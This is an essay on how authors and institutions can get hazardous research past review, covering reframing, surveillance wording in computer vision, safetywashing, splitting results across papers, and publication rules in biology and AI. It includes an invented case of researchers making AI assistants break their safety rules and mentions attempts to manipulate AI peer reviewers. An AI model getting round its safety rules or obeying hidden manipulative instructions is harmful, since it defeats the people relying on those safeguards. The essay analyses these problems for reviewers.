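Google's reviewers asked researchers to soften warnings they had already written. Authors can also choose reassuring words themselves, and in parts of AI research this is normal. Security researchers who break an AI system commonly describe the work as helping to defend it. Researchers who teach computers to find people in images may write that they are detecting "objects". Both descriptions can be accurate, so a reviewer can't easily use them as evidence.

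### Why an attack can be honest defensive work

Engineers can't repair a weakness that nobody has found, and a manufacturer may not believe it exists until somebody demonstrates it. Michael Lynn said his managers had him work on the router attack because Cisco insisted it was impossible. Similarly, an AI company that trains a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests learns how well the training works only when someone tries hard to defeat it.

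Keeping a flaw secret can also do harm, because attackers may discover it independently. USENIX, an association that runs computing conferences, makes this point in the guidelines for its 2026 Security Symposium. It expects researchers to report a flaw immediately to whoever can fix it, unless they have strong reasons to wait. The symposium welcomes papers on attacks against machine learning as well as defences, and asks authors to specify who the imagined attacker is and how practical the attack would be.

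But *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) warns that publication can also help attackers by disclosing tools, methods or vulnerabilities. USENIX gives examples of research that serves both sides. Faster ways to find flaws in programs help both the people who repair software and the people who break into it. Research on why some people fall for fraudulent messages (phishing) can help a company protect its staff or help a criminal choose victims.

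An author who writes that such work "will help defenders" is telling the truth, but the same claim would be true of a paper that helped attackers far more. A reviewer therefore can't tell from the stated purpose alone which kind of paper it is. Similarly, the vaccine justification for synthesising horsepox was compatible with a serious risk.

### One experiment, two abstracts

Suppose a team finds a way to make three popular AI assistants ignore their safety rules. The abstract could begin in either of these invented ways:

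*We present a method that makes three widely used AI assistants break their safety rules in 80% of attempts.*

*We assess the robustness of safety rules in three widely used AI assistants and find that they fail in 80% of attempts.*

The first sounds like an attack and the second like an inspection, though the experiment and result are the same. A reviewer screening abstracts for hazards would probably stop at the first and might pass over the second.

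Some questions have the same answer whichever abstract the authors choose. Imagine that two teams have both submitted the second version, word for word.

| Question | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| What will the authors release? | Failure rates and a general description; only the three companies get the working program | The working program, ready to run |
| Whom did they warn? | All three companies, 90 days before submission | Nobody |
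| Did they test a defence? | Yes; it cut the attack's success rate from 80% to 15% | No; they recommend defences as future work |
| Who can use the result first? | The companies, which have had time to install the defence | Anyone who downloads the program |

Team A's paper is recognisably defensive. Team B's mainly helps attackers, at least at first, even if its authors sincerely want safer assistants. The reviewer can see this without guessing at anyone's motives, and can check most of the answers against the program, the letters to the companies and the test results.

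Reviewers still have to judge the answers. If anyone can download an assistant and run it privately, warning its developer protects fewer people, because the developer can't repair the copies already in use. Team A's 15% would mean little if the team had tested its defence only against the original attack, because a real attacker would adapt. If criminals already use the technique, Team B's program may give them nothing new while letting defenders test their own systems.

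### People described as "objects"

Some of the most detailed evidence on neutral wording comes from computer vision, the branch of AI that extracts information from images. *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2023; published in *Nature* in 2025) analysed more than 19,000 papers from the field's leading conference, dating from 1990 to 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cited papers from the conference. The researchers classed a patent as related to surveillance if it contained at least one of a set of indicator words. Among papers that any patent had cited, surveillance patents had cited half of those from the 1990s and 79% of those from the 2010s.

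A keyword search can't find what a paper omits, so six people also read 100 papers and 100 patents. They chose the papers at random from those published between 2010 and 2020 and paired each with a patent that cited it. The readers included computer-vision experts and people from outside the field. They went through each document line by line, including the figures, and developed categories for the kinds of data the technology extracted, discussing them until everyone agreed. They also looked for features that would make a technology harder to use for surveillance, so that they would not overlook evidence against their thesis.

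According to the Nature Asia press release, 90% of these papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about people. In the 2023 version, 68% of the documents concerned human bodies or body parts such as faces, and 1% dealt only with non-human subjects. Another 11% named generic targets such as "images" or "objects" and did not specify whether these included people.

Some authors explained their terms. One paper defined "objects" to include both things people handle and parts of the human body. In two less explicit papers, a reviewer who searched the text for words about people would have found nothing. One described its work as an improvement in classifying objects, but tiny labels in its first figure included "person" and "person sitting". The other had no people in its figures either, but its test images showed pedestrians on a pavement.

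Kalluri and colleagues gave examples of this pattern but did not measure how common it was. The 11% can't be used as a count, because some of those papers may have had no human target, and some papers that called people "objects" were included in the 90%. All the sampled papers had led to a patent, so the percentages don't describe computer vision as a whole. The study also defined human data broadly enough to include pictures of offices and roads.

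Most authors in the sample were open about studying people. The researchers relied on claims and demonstrations in the documents, and found human targets in nine papers out of ten. Titles also became more explicit, moving from words such as "shape" and "edge", typical of the 1990s, to "action" and "person" in the 2010s. Trinity College Dublin, where coauthor Abeba Birhane works, announced that jargon had increasingly hidden surveillance. The titles suggest a more complicated trend, since authors who mention people more often may still avoid discussing who will watch them.

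The word "object" isn't evidence of a plan to mislead anyone either. In 404 Media's *How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings*, Pratyusha Ria Kalluri says that using the word to mean a human "was not a default phenomenon", so the field must have adopted the habit at some point. Her coauthor Myra Cheng thinks this usage makes it easier for researchers to separate a method from its effects on people. But once "object detection" is the usual name for a task, a new researcher can use it without choosing to hide anything. The conference's reviewers came from the same field and would generally have known what "object" covered, but an outsider on an ethics board would be more likely to misunderstand it.

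### What authors wrote when a conference asked about harm

In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required every submission to include a statement on the work's possible consequences for society, good and bad. According to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), the organisers wanted authors to consider "potential nefarious uses" and what would happen if a system failed. Reviewers were to check that the statement was adequate, but they couldn't reject a paper on that basis alone.

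*AI Ethics Statements* (2021) examines all 1,898 final statements and summarises a closer reading of 300 of them. Those 300 cover privacy, jobs, the environment, efficiency and the reliability of the authors' systems. They differ in whether the effects they describe are good or bad, how specific they are and how certain they sound. Some include recommendations for limiting the harm. This variety makes the statements hard to compare as warnings, because a vague statement may come from an author who sees little risk, hasn't thought about it or would rather not say.

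Some evidence suggests that many authors didn't think about their broader impact statements for long. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) cites a survey of 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted papers that year. They were nonchalant about the statement and saw it as a "burden", although most had spent less than two hours writing it. That is very little time to work out how strangers might misuse a new system, though it may be enough for an abstract theorem. The survey was small, but its results are more consistent with haste than with an intent to deceive.

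The conference also let reviewers flag papers for ethical concerns, but only those with strong technical reviews went to a group of ethics advisers. Of the 13 papers that reached the advisers, the conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revise the impact statement or remove problematic data. Unlike removing data, revising a statement may leave the research itself unchanged. The published total combines the two conditions, so it doesn't show how many of the seven papers became less risky.

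### Progress in capability described as progress in safety

An AI developer can also label work as "safety" when it mainly makes a system more powerful. *Safetywashing* (2024) examines this possibility in benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI models. It compares dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with measures of their general ability, such as knowledge and reasoning. Many of the safety scores were closely correlated with general ability and with the amount of computing used in training.

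A developer could therefore improve such a score by building a larger model. Suppose a test of truthfulness counts how many popular misconceptions a model repeats. A model that has learned more facts will repeat fewer of them, even if nobody has tried to make it more honest. Presenting the higher score as a safety advance would be what the paper calls "safetywashing". A hazard reviewer might then scrutinize a paper on making models more capable less closely because it carries a safety label.

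*Safetywashing* proposes limiting the term "AI safety research" to goals that researchers can empirically separate from general capability gains. A reviewer could ask whether a model's safety score improved more than its general ability would predict. Like the questions about the two attack papers, this one is about results, so the paper's wording doesn't affect the answer.

One can reasonably object to drawing the line so firmly, because a model that gives fewer false answers about medicine is safer for its users in that respect, whether the improvement came from safety work or from a larger training run. The correlation weakens a developer's claim to have made a separate contribution to safety, but the improvement is still real. The same model may also have become more useful to someone planning harm, which a truthfulness score would not show.

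None of this research shows that authors intended to deceive a reviewer. Kalluri and colleagues documented habits of wording, the NeurIPS studies examined statements and attitudes, and *Safetywashing* found a correlation among test scores. An author may use a reassuring description out of habit or because they believe it. Someone who has always called people "objects" hasn't reframed anything, because they never used a franker description. To show concealment, an investigator would need evidence about a particular paper, such as a draft or message in which its authors described its purpose differently than they did to the reviewer.

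### Conference rules in 2026

NeurIPS (2026) uses a second round of review, mainly for papers that the technical reviewers flag. Ethics reviewers advise on possible harms and recommend changes, but only the programme committee decides whether to accept a paper. The committee may reject a paper for a gross violation of the conference's code of ethics, which it describes as rare. In past cases it gave the authors guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit.

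Some rules in the NeurIPS code don't depend on how authors describe their work. Authors who expose a security vulnerability should follow the system owner's disclosure procedures, and those who release a model with a high risk of misuse should include safeguards. Other rules are easier to satisfy through wording. For example, the conference refuses research "whose primary goal" is to make weapons more lethal, but a reviewer usually learns the goal from the author. Dutch officials had the same difficulty with Fouchier's claim that his work was basic research. The code also limits surveillance and has a rule against using it to predict protected categories. If a paper calls its subject "object detection", a reviewer has to notice that the objects are people before applying that rule.

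USENIX asked for more detail at its 2026 Security Symposium, held in August, and required every paper to include an appendix on ethics. Authors had to consider everyone whom the research or its publication might affect, describe the harms they had not prevented and explain why they had decided to publish. In its guidelines, USENIX told them not to pick a decision first and then find an argument for it, and warned that sometimes the most ethical choice is not to publish. Authors also had to report whom they had told about any vulnerability and what happened as a result. Reviewers could reject a paper if its authors had not disclosed the vulnerability before submission and had no convincing reason for the delay.

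The requirement had started awkwardly a year earlier. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, in *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, studied the rules of four leading security conferences and interviewed 20 researchers. They report that USENIX rejected over 20% of papers in its first 2025 cycle, primarily because the ethics section was missing. This figure measures how many authors overlooked a new rule. It is almost no help in estimating how many papers were dangerous, because the check rejected harmless papers that lacked the section and could pass hazardous ones that had a tidy one.

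One argument Hantke and colleagues heard for requiring the section in every paper was that the papers with the most ethical problems are "the ones that don't realize that ethics is applicable". More than half of the interviewees said writing the section helped them think about their research. But two junior researchers admitted copying text from other papers or having a language model write it. A senior interviewee expected this to happen less as authors got used to the rule.

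For papers submitted since August 2026, USENIX strongly encourages an ethics appendix but no longer requires one. Reviewers must still consider the ethics of every paper, may ask authors for more information and may reject a paper on ethical grounds. The organisers expect established kinds of research to need little analysis and want to save the effort for new or substantial risks. The change is a sensible response to copied ethics sections, but it gives authors who fail to recognise a risk less reason to look for one.

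The new rules also require an author who withholds a program or dataset to explain why in writing, but only encourage one who releases an attack program to discuss the ethics of doing so. Under USENIX's 2026 rules, a paper could already be rejected if its authors kept such material private without a satisfactory reason, though USENIX recognised that some exploits should stay private. There is a good scientific case for release, because other researchers can't check a result they can't reproduce. USENIX now also asks authors to let reviewers see material that will not become public, if at all possible. Reviewers can then examine what an attack program does instead of relying on the abstract.

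These checks work only if someone notices the problem in time. Some security conferences have an ethics committee, which generally examines papers that other reviewers have flagged. Some interviewees worried that reviewers who are technical specialists would miss ethical concerns. The committee can question the authors and advise rejection, but the programme chairs make the decision. One interviewee had seen a leading conference reject a paper on ethical grounds and another conference accept it. USENIX lets authors give talks and post their papers online during review, so an attack may already be public when the committee first reads about it.

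## Splitting a result across papers and the rules written against it

There seems to be no documented case of authors dividing hazardous research so that each part would pass review. The closest case is Daniel Bernstein's encryption program, which he submitted without a component it needed to work, but he explained the omission to the State Department.

*Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (2019), a paper on when to release machine-learning research, describes two problems that can arise even when authors are honest. In the "composition problem", two innocent-looking pieces of research combine to allow serious misuse. In the "slow drip problem", a field advances so gradually that it is hard to say which research is dangerous.

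As with reviewer shopping, the lack of cases is only weak evidence that deliberate splitting is rare. It may still be uncommon, because it takes a long time, a rival may publish the missing part first, and leading journals prefer complete results. An author who wants to avoid a reviewer can also usually find an easier way.

### Splitting and ordinary division

Scientists often divide their work for reasons unrelated to hazard review. The parts of a large project finish at different times and need different specialists. Some authors also cut one study into several thin papers, a habit known as salami slicing, because universities and funders count publications. This wastes editors' time, but these authors want every paper noticed, whereas an author who splits a result to avoid review wants the reviewer to miss the connection between the papers.

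An investigator could look at where the authors split the work and what they told the editor. Splitting a method just before the step that makes it dangerous and not mentioning the companion paper in the cover letter would be suspicious, but it would not prove intent, because the same gap can also appear when a student leaves before finishing the last experiment.

Spreading a method over several papers can make it slightly safer, since a malicious reader has to find the parts and fit them together. *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark that measures how much dangerous scientific knowledge AI models give away, separately rates how easily someone could find each claim in public sources and how hard it would be to combine scattered sources into the model's answer. An answer can be rated high-risk even if every claim in it is public, provided the model is the first to combine them into a workable harmful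 procedure. By that standard, the horsepox researchers' argument that the methods were already published in pieces is not a complete defence.

Reviewing papers one at a time can also exaggerate a danger. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* criticises dual-use review for focusing on discrete "pieces" of research and overlooking the less tangible obstacles to turning any one of them into a weapon.

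### A worked example

Suppose a reviewer gives each paper a hazard score and blocks anything above 5. Papers A, B and C each score 3. A and B largely overlap, so together they score only 4. C supplies what the other two lack, and all three together score 8. The authors submit A first, then B, then C.

| Paper | Score alone | What it adds | Total if published |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 4 |
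| C | 3 | 4 | 8 |

If the reviewer scores each paper separately, all three pass. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) proposed this kind of scoring for AI research, in which each reviewer adds up several scores for a paper and the journal averages the totals. Extra reviewers would not help, because 3 is the correct score for each paper.

A more careful reviewer asks what each paper adds to those already published. Paper C then stands out because it adds 4, but that is still under the limit. The reviewer could block C by rejecting any paper that adds more than 3, but authors could then split the work into eight papers that each add 1 and still reach 8. Only a limit on the cumulative total reliably stops the last step, in this case from 4 to 8.

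The reviewer has to score the papers together to find that total. Adding their separate scores would give 6 for A and B, and the reviewer would block B even though the pair scores only 4.

The cumulative test is hard on whoever comes last. C's author may lose years of work while A and B stay published, even though C is no more dangerous by itself than either of them and would have passed with a 3 if it had arrived first. C's author may never have met the people who wrote A and B. Authors who understood this would rush to publish before the total neared the limit, and hazard reviewers don't want to encourage haste. The total also never falls, so once A and B are published, the reviewer must block every later paper that adds more than 1.

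The reviewer could ask C's author to cut the paper until it adds no more than 1, though little might be left. Another option is to apply the cumulative test only within a single project, with one file covering all its papers. This is fairer, because authors who divide their own work can expect a reviewer to judge the parts together. But it misses the danger when A, B and C come from unconnected authors, since a reader can combine their papers just as easily. It also requires defining a project, and authors would have an incentive to keep that definition narrow.

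### The environmental rule against segmentation

American environmental lawyers have argued over that definition for decades. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), signed in 1970, requires federal agencies to write a detailed statement before they build, fund or approve anything that would significantly affect the environment. A long road might need a statement even if each mile, assessed alone, would seem insignificant. Regulations issued in 1978 therefore barred agencies from avoiding a finding of significance by breaking an action into small parts, which lawyers call segmentation.

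In *Thomas v. Peterson* (1985), a federal appeals court required the Forest Service to assess a logging road together with the timber sales it was meant to serve, because neither would have gone ahead without the other. The Forest Service had assessed them separately. In such cases, courts often asked whether each part would have been worth doing alone. A hazard reviewer could ask the same about a paper that makes little sense without its companion.

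The rule is much weaker now. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) finished repealing the regulations in January. The council, which advises the president, had issued them under a presidential order that Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. It concluded that without the order it had no authority to bind other agencies. It received about 108,000 comments, mostly form letters, and made no changes in response.

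Agencies now rely on their own procedures. According to the Environmental Law Institute's *NEPA Roundup*, the Department of Energy planned to keep only minimal regulations and put the rest in guidance. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, objected to what it called the Interior Department's "inappropriate approach to segmentation and connected actions" and made the same objection in its comments on the Agriculture Department's rule.

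The Supreme Court's decision in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (May 2025) also made segmentation harder to challenge. The case concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The federal board that approves railways had written more than 3,600 pages on the project without fully analysing the additional drilling and refining the railway might lead to. An appeals court faulted the board for this, but the Supreme Court reversed. It held that an agency does not have to assess separate projects, even foreseeable ones, and that courts should defer to an agency's reasonable choice of how far its review should extend.

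The ruling did not make segmentation lawful. Nobody had split the drilling and refining off from the railway to avoid assessment. Other parties would carry them out, if anyone did, and the board had no power over them. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, accepted that some neighbouring projects might count as a single project, such as a ski resort and houses built next door at the same time. But he saw a possible "gray area" and told courts to defer to the agency there too.

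Judicial deference is a problem for a rule against segmentation because the agency that defines the project also has to assess it, and a narrower project means less work. According to *One Year After Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2026), appeals courts have extended the ruling to environmental assessments, the shorter documents agencies write when they expect no significant effects or aren't sure. One court held that deference applies with "even greater force" to these assessments. A divided project is likely to have several of them. NAEP, an association of environmental professionals, counted 13 decisions published in 2025 after the Supreme Court's ruling, and agencies won nearly all of them. The count covers NEPA cases in general, so it is only a rough guide to how a segmentation claim would fare.

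### Classification by compilation

An agency can release facts that are harmless separately but give something away to an adversary who collects them. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which set out a uniform system for classifying government secrets, allows officials to classify a collection of unclassified items. *§ 1203.302* of NASA's regulations restates the conditions that the collection must reveal an additional association or relationship that itself deserves classification, and that the separate items must not already reveal it.

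Quist (1991), in *Classification of Compilations of Information*, argued against classifying a compilation when the compiler has gathered facts without adding any. Quist was a classification officer at Oak Ridge, a US nuclear site, and wrote under an earlier order. He pointed out that an adversary can gather the same facts, so classifying the collection costs money, protects little and makes other secrecy markings less credible. He relied on what nuclear officials call the keystone principle, which forbids dividing a secret into parts that are all unclassified. If unclassified parts reveal a secret when assembled, an official should have classified at least one of them.

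Under the keystone principle, the reviewer in the scoring example would hold back one of the three papers from the start. A government that plans a whole programme can do this because it knows what is coming, but a journal editor who has only paper A cannot.

Quist also reasoned that an unclassified item does no damage by definition, so any number of them do no damage either. This follows only if the total damage is the sum of the damage from each item. In the scoring example it is not, because C is more harmful alongside A and B than alone. The keystone argument is stronger because it allows for parts that become dangerous in combination.

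*Taylor v. Department of the Army* (1982), a court case Quist describes, shows how readers can do the splitting. A reporter asked for ratings of the resources of all 168 of the Army's major combat units. An Army regulation listed a single unit's ratings as unclassified, but the Army refused to release the full set, partly because it considered the compilation classified. The trial judge ordered the release, noting that different people could obtain the full set by requesting the ratings one by one, though the Army insisted it would have caught them early. An appeals court sided with the Army. By then the Army had changed its regulation to classify even a single unit's ratings, as the keystone principle would have recommended.

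Quist also considered a cumulative score for information that was already classified. If releasing one Confidential item does 1 unit of damage and releasing one Secret item does 100, a collection of 100 different Confidential items should count as Secret. He thought this sound in theory but recommended against adopting it. One report might contain 60 Confidential items and another 50. An employee cleared only for Confidential material could read both, though the 110 items together would count as Secret under this rule. He cites a similar puzzle about missile silos. If the location of one silo is unclassified and a list of all 500 is classified, it is unclear how to classify a list of 23 or 499.

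A reviewer of published papers would have only one total to track, because everyone can read all of the papers. That would make tracking easier, but the scoring would be just as arbitrary, and blocking a paper because of the score could harm an author much more than reclassifying a file harms an agency.

Officials cannot classify most hazardous research. Under the order Quist worked with, they could classify only information that the government owned, had produced for it, or controlled. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* explains that a 1985 directive allowed fundamental research to be only open or classified. Classifying the H5N1 papers was impractical because the scientists had done the work in an unclassified setting. Nuclear weapons research is an exception. Quist notes that the ownership requirement does not explicitly apply to information restricted under the Atomic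 Energy Act.

### The *Progressive* case

In 1979 the US government used the Atomic Energy Act to stop *The Progressive*, a monthly magazine in Wisconsin, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. Its author, the freelance writer Howard Morland, said he had assembled it from open sources, not classified documents. He and the editors wanted to show that secrecy about nuclear weapons mainly prevented public debate.

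The government argued that it could restrict even public information if compiling it created a threat of immediate and irreparable harm. This was classification by compilation, applied to a private citizen. In March Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction. He said the article contained important concepts that he could not find in public sources, so the ruling did not rest on compilation alone. He doubted that anyone could use the article as a do-it-yourself guide, but feared it might help a country build a bomb sooner. Unlike a mistaken ban, a mistaken publication could not be reversed.

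Morland and the judge could both have been right about the sources. An author who works out something new from public facts adds what Quist calls substantive value, and Quist's rule against classifying compilations does not protect such work from classification. So "I used only open sources" is a weaker defence than it sounds, for a biologist as well as for Morland.

The injunction lasted about six months. Then Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons in his spare time, wrote to a senator about the case. His letter covered material similar to that in Morland's article, and he sent copies to newspapers. The *Madison Press Connection* printed the letter on 16 September. The government dropped its suit the next day, before the appeals court had ruled, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue.

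The injunction could bind Morland and the magazine, but the pieces were still available to anyone willing to do similar work, and the lawsuit had shown publicly that the work was worth doing. Hansen was responding to the case, so the government probably helped cause the disclosure that defeated its suit. Quist later remarked of restricted nuclear information in general that classifying it would usually be futile if the government could not control its spread. Still, Hansen was unusually persistent and already knew the subject. If the pieces had required rarer skills to assemble, the injunction might have lasted much longer.

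## How reviewers can anticipate these moves

Howard Morland had already finished his article when the government took *The Progressive* to court. Most of the reviewers in these cases also came in late, after the authors had spent months on the work and sometimes described it in public. Most remedies bring reviewers in earlier or let them see more than a single manuscript. Each counters only one or two of the five moves, so reviewers need several and have to decide which are worth the trouble they cause.

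### Where US policy on dangerous pathogens stands

The US policy on high-risk biology combines several of these remedies, but it arrived late. A 2024 version was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, the White House issued Executive Order 14292, which gave its science office 120 days to revise or replace that version, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also called for ending federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research", roughly meaning work that makes a biological agent more harmful. Reason (2025) reported in September that the deadlines had passed with no new policy. The replacement is dated 20 July 2026, and the administration released it on 28 July, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*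 (2026).

The policy can't work until agencies and universities put much of it into practice. Funding agencies have 120 days to issue guidance, and institutions have 180 days to set up review committees. The 2025 order's suspension of federally funded work that might be dangerous stays in force until the agencies have issued their guidance and the new reviews exist.

The policy has no specific rule for talks or for preprints (papers posted before peer review). Its paragraph on publication covers journals and "publication outlets", which it doesn't define. A preprint server might count as an outlet, but the policy only recommends that outlets consider setting up review procedures. Talks and preprints could still come under the policy indirectly. It instructs institutions to avoid releasing information that would compromise national security. A project that goes to the independent review body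 also needs a risk mitigation plan, which can include "information sharing management", and the lead scientist must follow the plan as a condition of funding. An agency could use such a plan to require clearance for a seminar. But a project has no such plan if its lead scientist attests that it raises no concern and nobody disagrees.

This matters less for the most dangerous experiments, because the policy is meant to stop them before there is anything to publish. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson (2026) interprets the policy as prohibiting experiments like those of Fouchier and Kawaoka. This matters more for work that turns out to be hazardous only after it has begun.

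### A file that starts with the project

A reviewer can counter splitting by keeping a file of each project's protocols, manuscripts, talks and datasets from the start. When a new paper arrives, the reviewer asks what a reader could do with everything the project has released, as in the cumulative scoring example. The file also makes reframing harder, because it preserves the first description of the work. If an author told a funder that a program would break into routers and now tells a journal that it assesses their resilience, the reviewer can ask what changed.

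The US Government policy contains part of this remedy. Lead scientists must keep evaluating their work against its definitions. At least once a year, an institutional committee must re-examine each funded project that went through independent review, and it must keep records of compliance. Early review can also make up for gaps in the biosecurity rules, as Berger and colleagues concluded about a hypothetical US horsepox project.

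Biosafety committees may soon review more projects. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) presents a draft policy that would extend the agency's biosafety rules from recombinant or synthetic genetic material to all biohazards, with less paperwork for low-risk research. But these committees mainly look for accident risks. If they only check more projects for those risks, they won't necessarily ask whether anyone should publish the methods.

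A cumulative file takes staff time and is dangerous to keep, because it brings together information that a malicious reader would otherwise have to find in several places. The institution therefore has to protect it. Reviewers who keep such a file can still miss a discovery that nobody foresaw, as the NSA did when it read Ron Rivest's grant application. If someone outside the project publishes the missing piece, the project's file won't include it.

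### Rules that follow the content

When a rule applies to only one medium, authors can use another, as they could when the rules on encryption code exempted print. A broader rule would cover the same information whether it appeared in a paper, talk, code repository or blog post. The reviewer would decide once which details the author may release in any outlet, and only a release that went beyond those details would need a new decision.

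Requiring clearance for results, rather than for each talk, could be less work than it sounds, because a researcher could give ten seminars on the cleared results without asking each time. The Dutch government's approach to H5N1 took more work, because officials had to consider whether individual emails and conference visits were exports. A government that tried to license every talk would also face free-speech objections, at least in the United States. Funders and employers are better placed to require clearance, because researchers agree to their terms in return for money or a job.

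It is hard to decide when two releases contain the same information. A paragraph about an attack and a program that performs it may express the same idea, but a reader can do much more with the program. The reviewer therefore has to specify the permitted level of detail as well as the subject. Even then, a speaker may say too much when answering a question, but an honest speaker would at least know where to stop if the reviewer had set clear limits in advance.

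### Reporting changes after approval

The moderators of the Reddit forum alleged that the Zurich team switched to personalised arguments after its ethics committee had approved a different plan. If authors had to report such changes, they could no longer treat approval of one plan as approval of another.

The US policy has a strict version of this duty. If a project may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, the lead scientist must stop at once and notify the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. Someone who fails to recognise and report the change can lose current funding and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years. According to Applied Clinical Trials, the FDA has proposed a similar sanction for clinical trials. It wanted to be able to halt a trial if researchers significantly changed the protocol without approval from an ethics board.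 It could lift the halt if the sponsor replaced the investigator or hired a monitor.

The penalty for failing to recognise a change could discourage scientists from reporting it later. A scientist who notices in June that an experiment became dangerous in March can report it and risk punishment for the delay, or keep quiet and hope that nobody checks. Reviewers would get more honest late reports if they treated those reports more leniently than changes they discovered themselves. Reviewers also need to distinguish major changes from minor ones. Investigators already complain that they have to stop collecting data while a board considers a small amendment. A reviewer could require approval before a change in method or in what the authors will release, and ask only to be notified of other changes.

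Some authors won't report changes they make after approval, so reviewers need to audit published papers. Suppose a reviewer has approved 200 papers, and authors then changed 10 of them without notice. The reviewer picks 20 of the 200 at random and compares each published version with the approved one. This covers a tenth of the papers, so if the check never misses a change, it will find one changed paper on average.

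But it will quite often find none. The chance that the first changed paper falls outside the sample is 180/200. If it does, the chance for the second is 179/199, and so on down to 171/191 for the tenth. Multiplying the ten fractions gives about 0.34. The result depends heavily on the size of the sample and the quality of the check:

| Papers checked | Changes the check notices | Changed papers found on average | Chance of finding none |
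|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | All | 1 | 34% |
| 20 | Half | 0.5 | 60% |
| 50 | All | 2.5 | 5% |

A reviewer who checks 20 papers and finds nothing wrong therefore has little reason to conclude that nobody has changed anything. Checking 50, a quarter of the papers, is far more informative. The US policy sets the same share as the ceiling for its yearly audit of negative attestations. But that audit covers what scientists said before the work began. To find later changes, the auditors would also have to look at what the scientists did and published.

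Even with the larger audit, each author who changed a paper has a 75% chance of not being selected. Whether the audit deters anyone depends on the penalty and on whether authors believe the reviewer will impose it.

### Disclosing earlier refusals

In 2002 the FDA proposed making sponsors and investigators tell an ethics board about earlier reviews of the same study, to counter reviewer shopping. The details proved difficult to work out, and the proposal was later abandoned. The FDA asked whether investigators should have to report that a board had refused a colleague's application for the same protocol, and what should happen if the second board learned of a refusal after approving the study. It also had to decide which decisions counted as unfavourable, since a board may reject a study, ask for significant changes, or approve it with conditions. Disclosing only unfavourable decisions would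 imply that refusals are more likely to be right than approvals. A second board might then turn down a good study "defensively", particularly if the first board belonged to a well-known institution. To judge an earlier decision, the second board would need the reasons for it, but the rules did not generally require boards to record why they had approved a study.

Commenters disagreed about whether FDA's proposal was necessary. Nelson, a supporter quoted in *Under scrutiny*, thought that keeping the results of earlier reviews from a committee "undercuts public trust". Opponents wanted evidence that the existing safeguards were failing. According to FDA's January 2006 notice withdrawing the proposal, many feared that a system for exchanging information among boards would add a lot of work, especially for studies at many sites, without protecting participants any better. Others expected delays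 while one board waited to hear from another. FDA had found little evidence of shopping but left itself free to return to the subject.

The workload objections mostly concerned boards exchanging information with one another. Asking the author a question takes much less work. *Making Security Viral* (Mackelprang, Adamala and colleagues, 2022) proposes a questionnaire for journals that publish engineering biology. Authors would report whether another journal had rejected the work over security concerns, and whether an institution, funder or government panel had evaluated it. For the horsepox paper, a truthful answer would have put any earlier rejection over security concerns on record before the PLOS committee decided.

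An author can lie on a form. Mackelprang and colleagues want journals to publish the answers, which would make lying riskier because the editor who refused the paper might read them. The form should ask about every earlier submission and any security concern the editors raised, because a question about refusals alone would miss an application withdrawn before it could be refused, as in the emergency trial that Spellecy and May describe. It should also ask for the earlier reviewer's reasons and the author's reply, so that one cautious editor can't block a paper at every journal.

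### Terms for outside coauthors

Outside coauthors are easiest to deal with before the research starts, when nobody has a finished paper to defend. A company and a university researcher could agree in writing on who will review the paper for hazards, how long the review may take, what justifies a cut, who settles disagreements, and whether the researcher may publish alone if the company objects.

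The closest precedent in these cases is the research grant. Leonard Adleman's, for example, required him to show the NSF sensitive results before publication. The US policy requires applicants to name key personnel, including foreign collaborators, and report changes, which gives funders some of the information they would need to extend such terms to coauthors.

Coauthors will accept such an agreement only if it is narrow. A tenured professor has little reason to give a company a veto, but might accept a 30-day delay if the company has to identify a danger to other people. If Google and Emily Bender had agreed to such terms in September 2020, missing references would not have been grounds for withdrawing the paper. Lawyers may take weeks to negotiate the agreement, which is far too long for a small project. It also won't bind a researcher who joins late without signing or who makes the same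 discovery independently.

### A second reader without the author's framing

A reviewer can counter reframing by giving a colleague the paper's methods, results, figures and code, but not its title, abstract, introduction or cover letter. The colleague writes down what the work would enable someone to do, and the reviewer compares this with the author's account. In computer vision, for example, a reader could find pedestrians in the test images of a paper whose text never mentioned people.

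There seems to be no record of a hazard reviewer using exactly this method, but two proposals are similar. Mackelprang and colleagues recommend three to five security reviewers for papers with step-by-step instructions for building certain dangerous viruses, because experts often disagree about biological threats. RAND's working paper *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies adopt objective criteria that both experts and AI systems could use to identify dangerous gain-of-function research. Such criteria would give the second reader specific questions to answer and make it easier to see why two readers disagreed.

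Removing the author's explanation can also cause mistakes. In December 2011, NSABB's members took a more alarming view of the H5N1 viruses than most of them held after the authors clarified the papers. A reader who sees only a method may similarly miss that it works on a weakened strain but not on a dangerous one. The second reader should therefore write down a first judgement and then see the explanation. If the explanation changes that judgement, the reviewer can check whether a fact or only the wording changed it.

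Bringing in another expert takes time that journals already struggle to find. Using an AI system instead would take less expert time, but authors have tried to manipulate AI readers too.

### Hidden instructions in peer review

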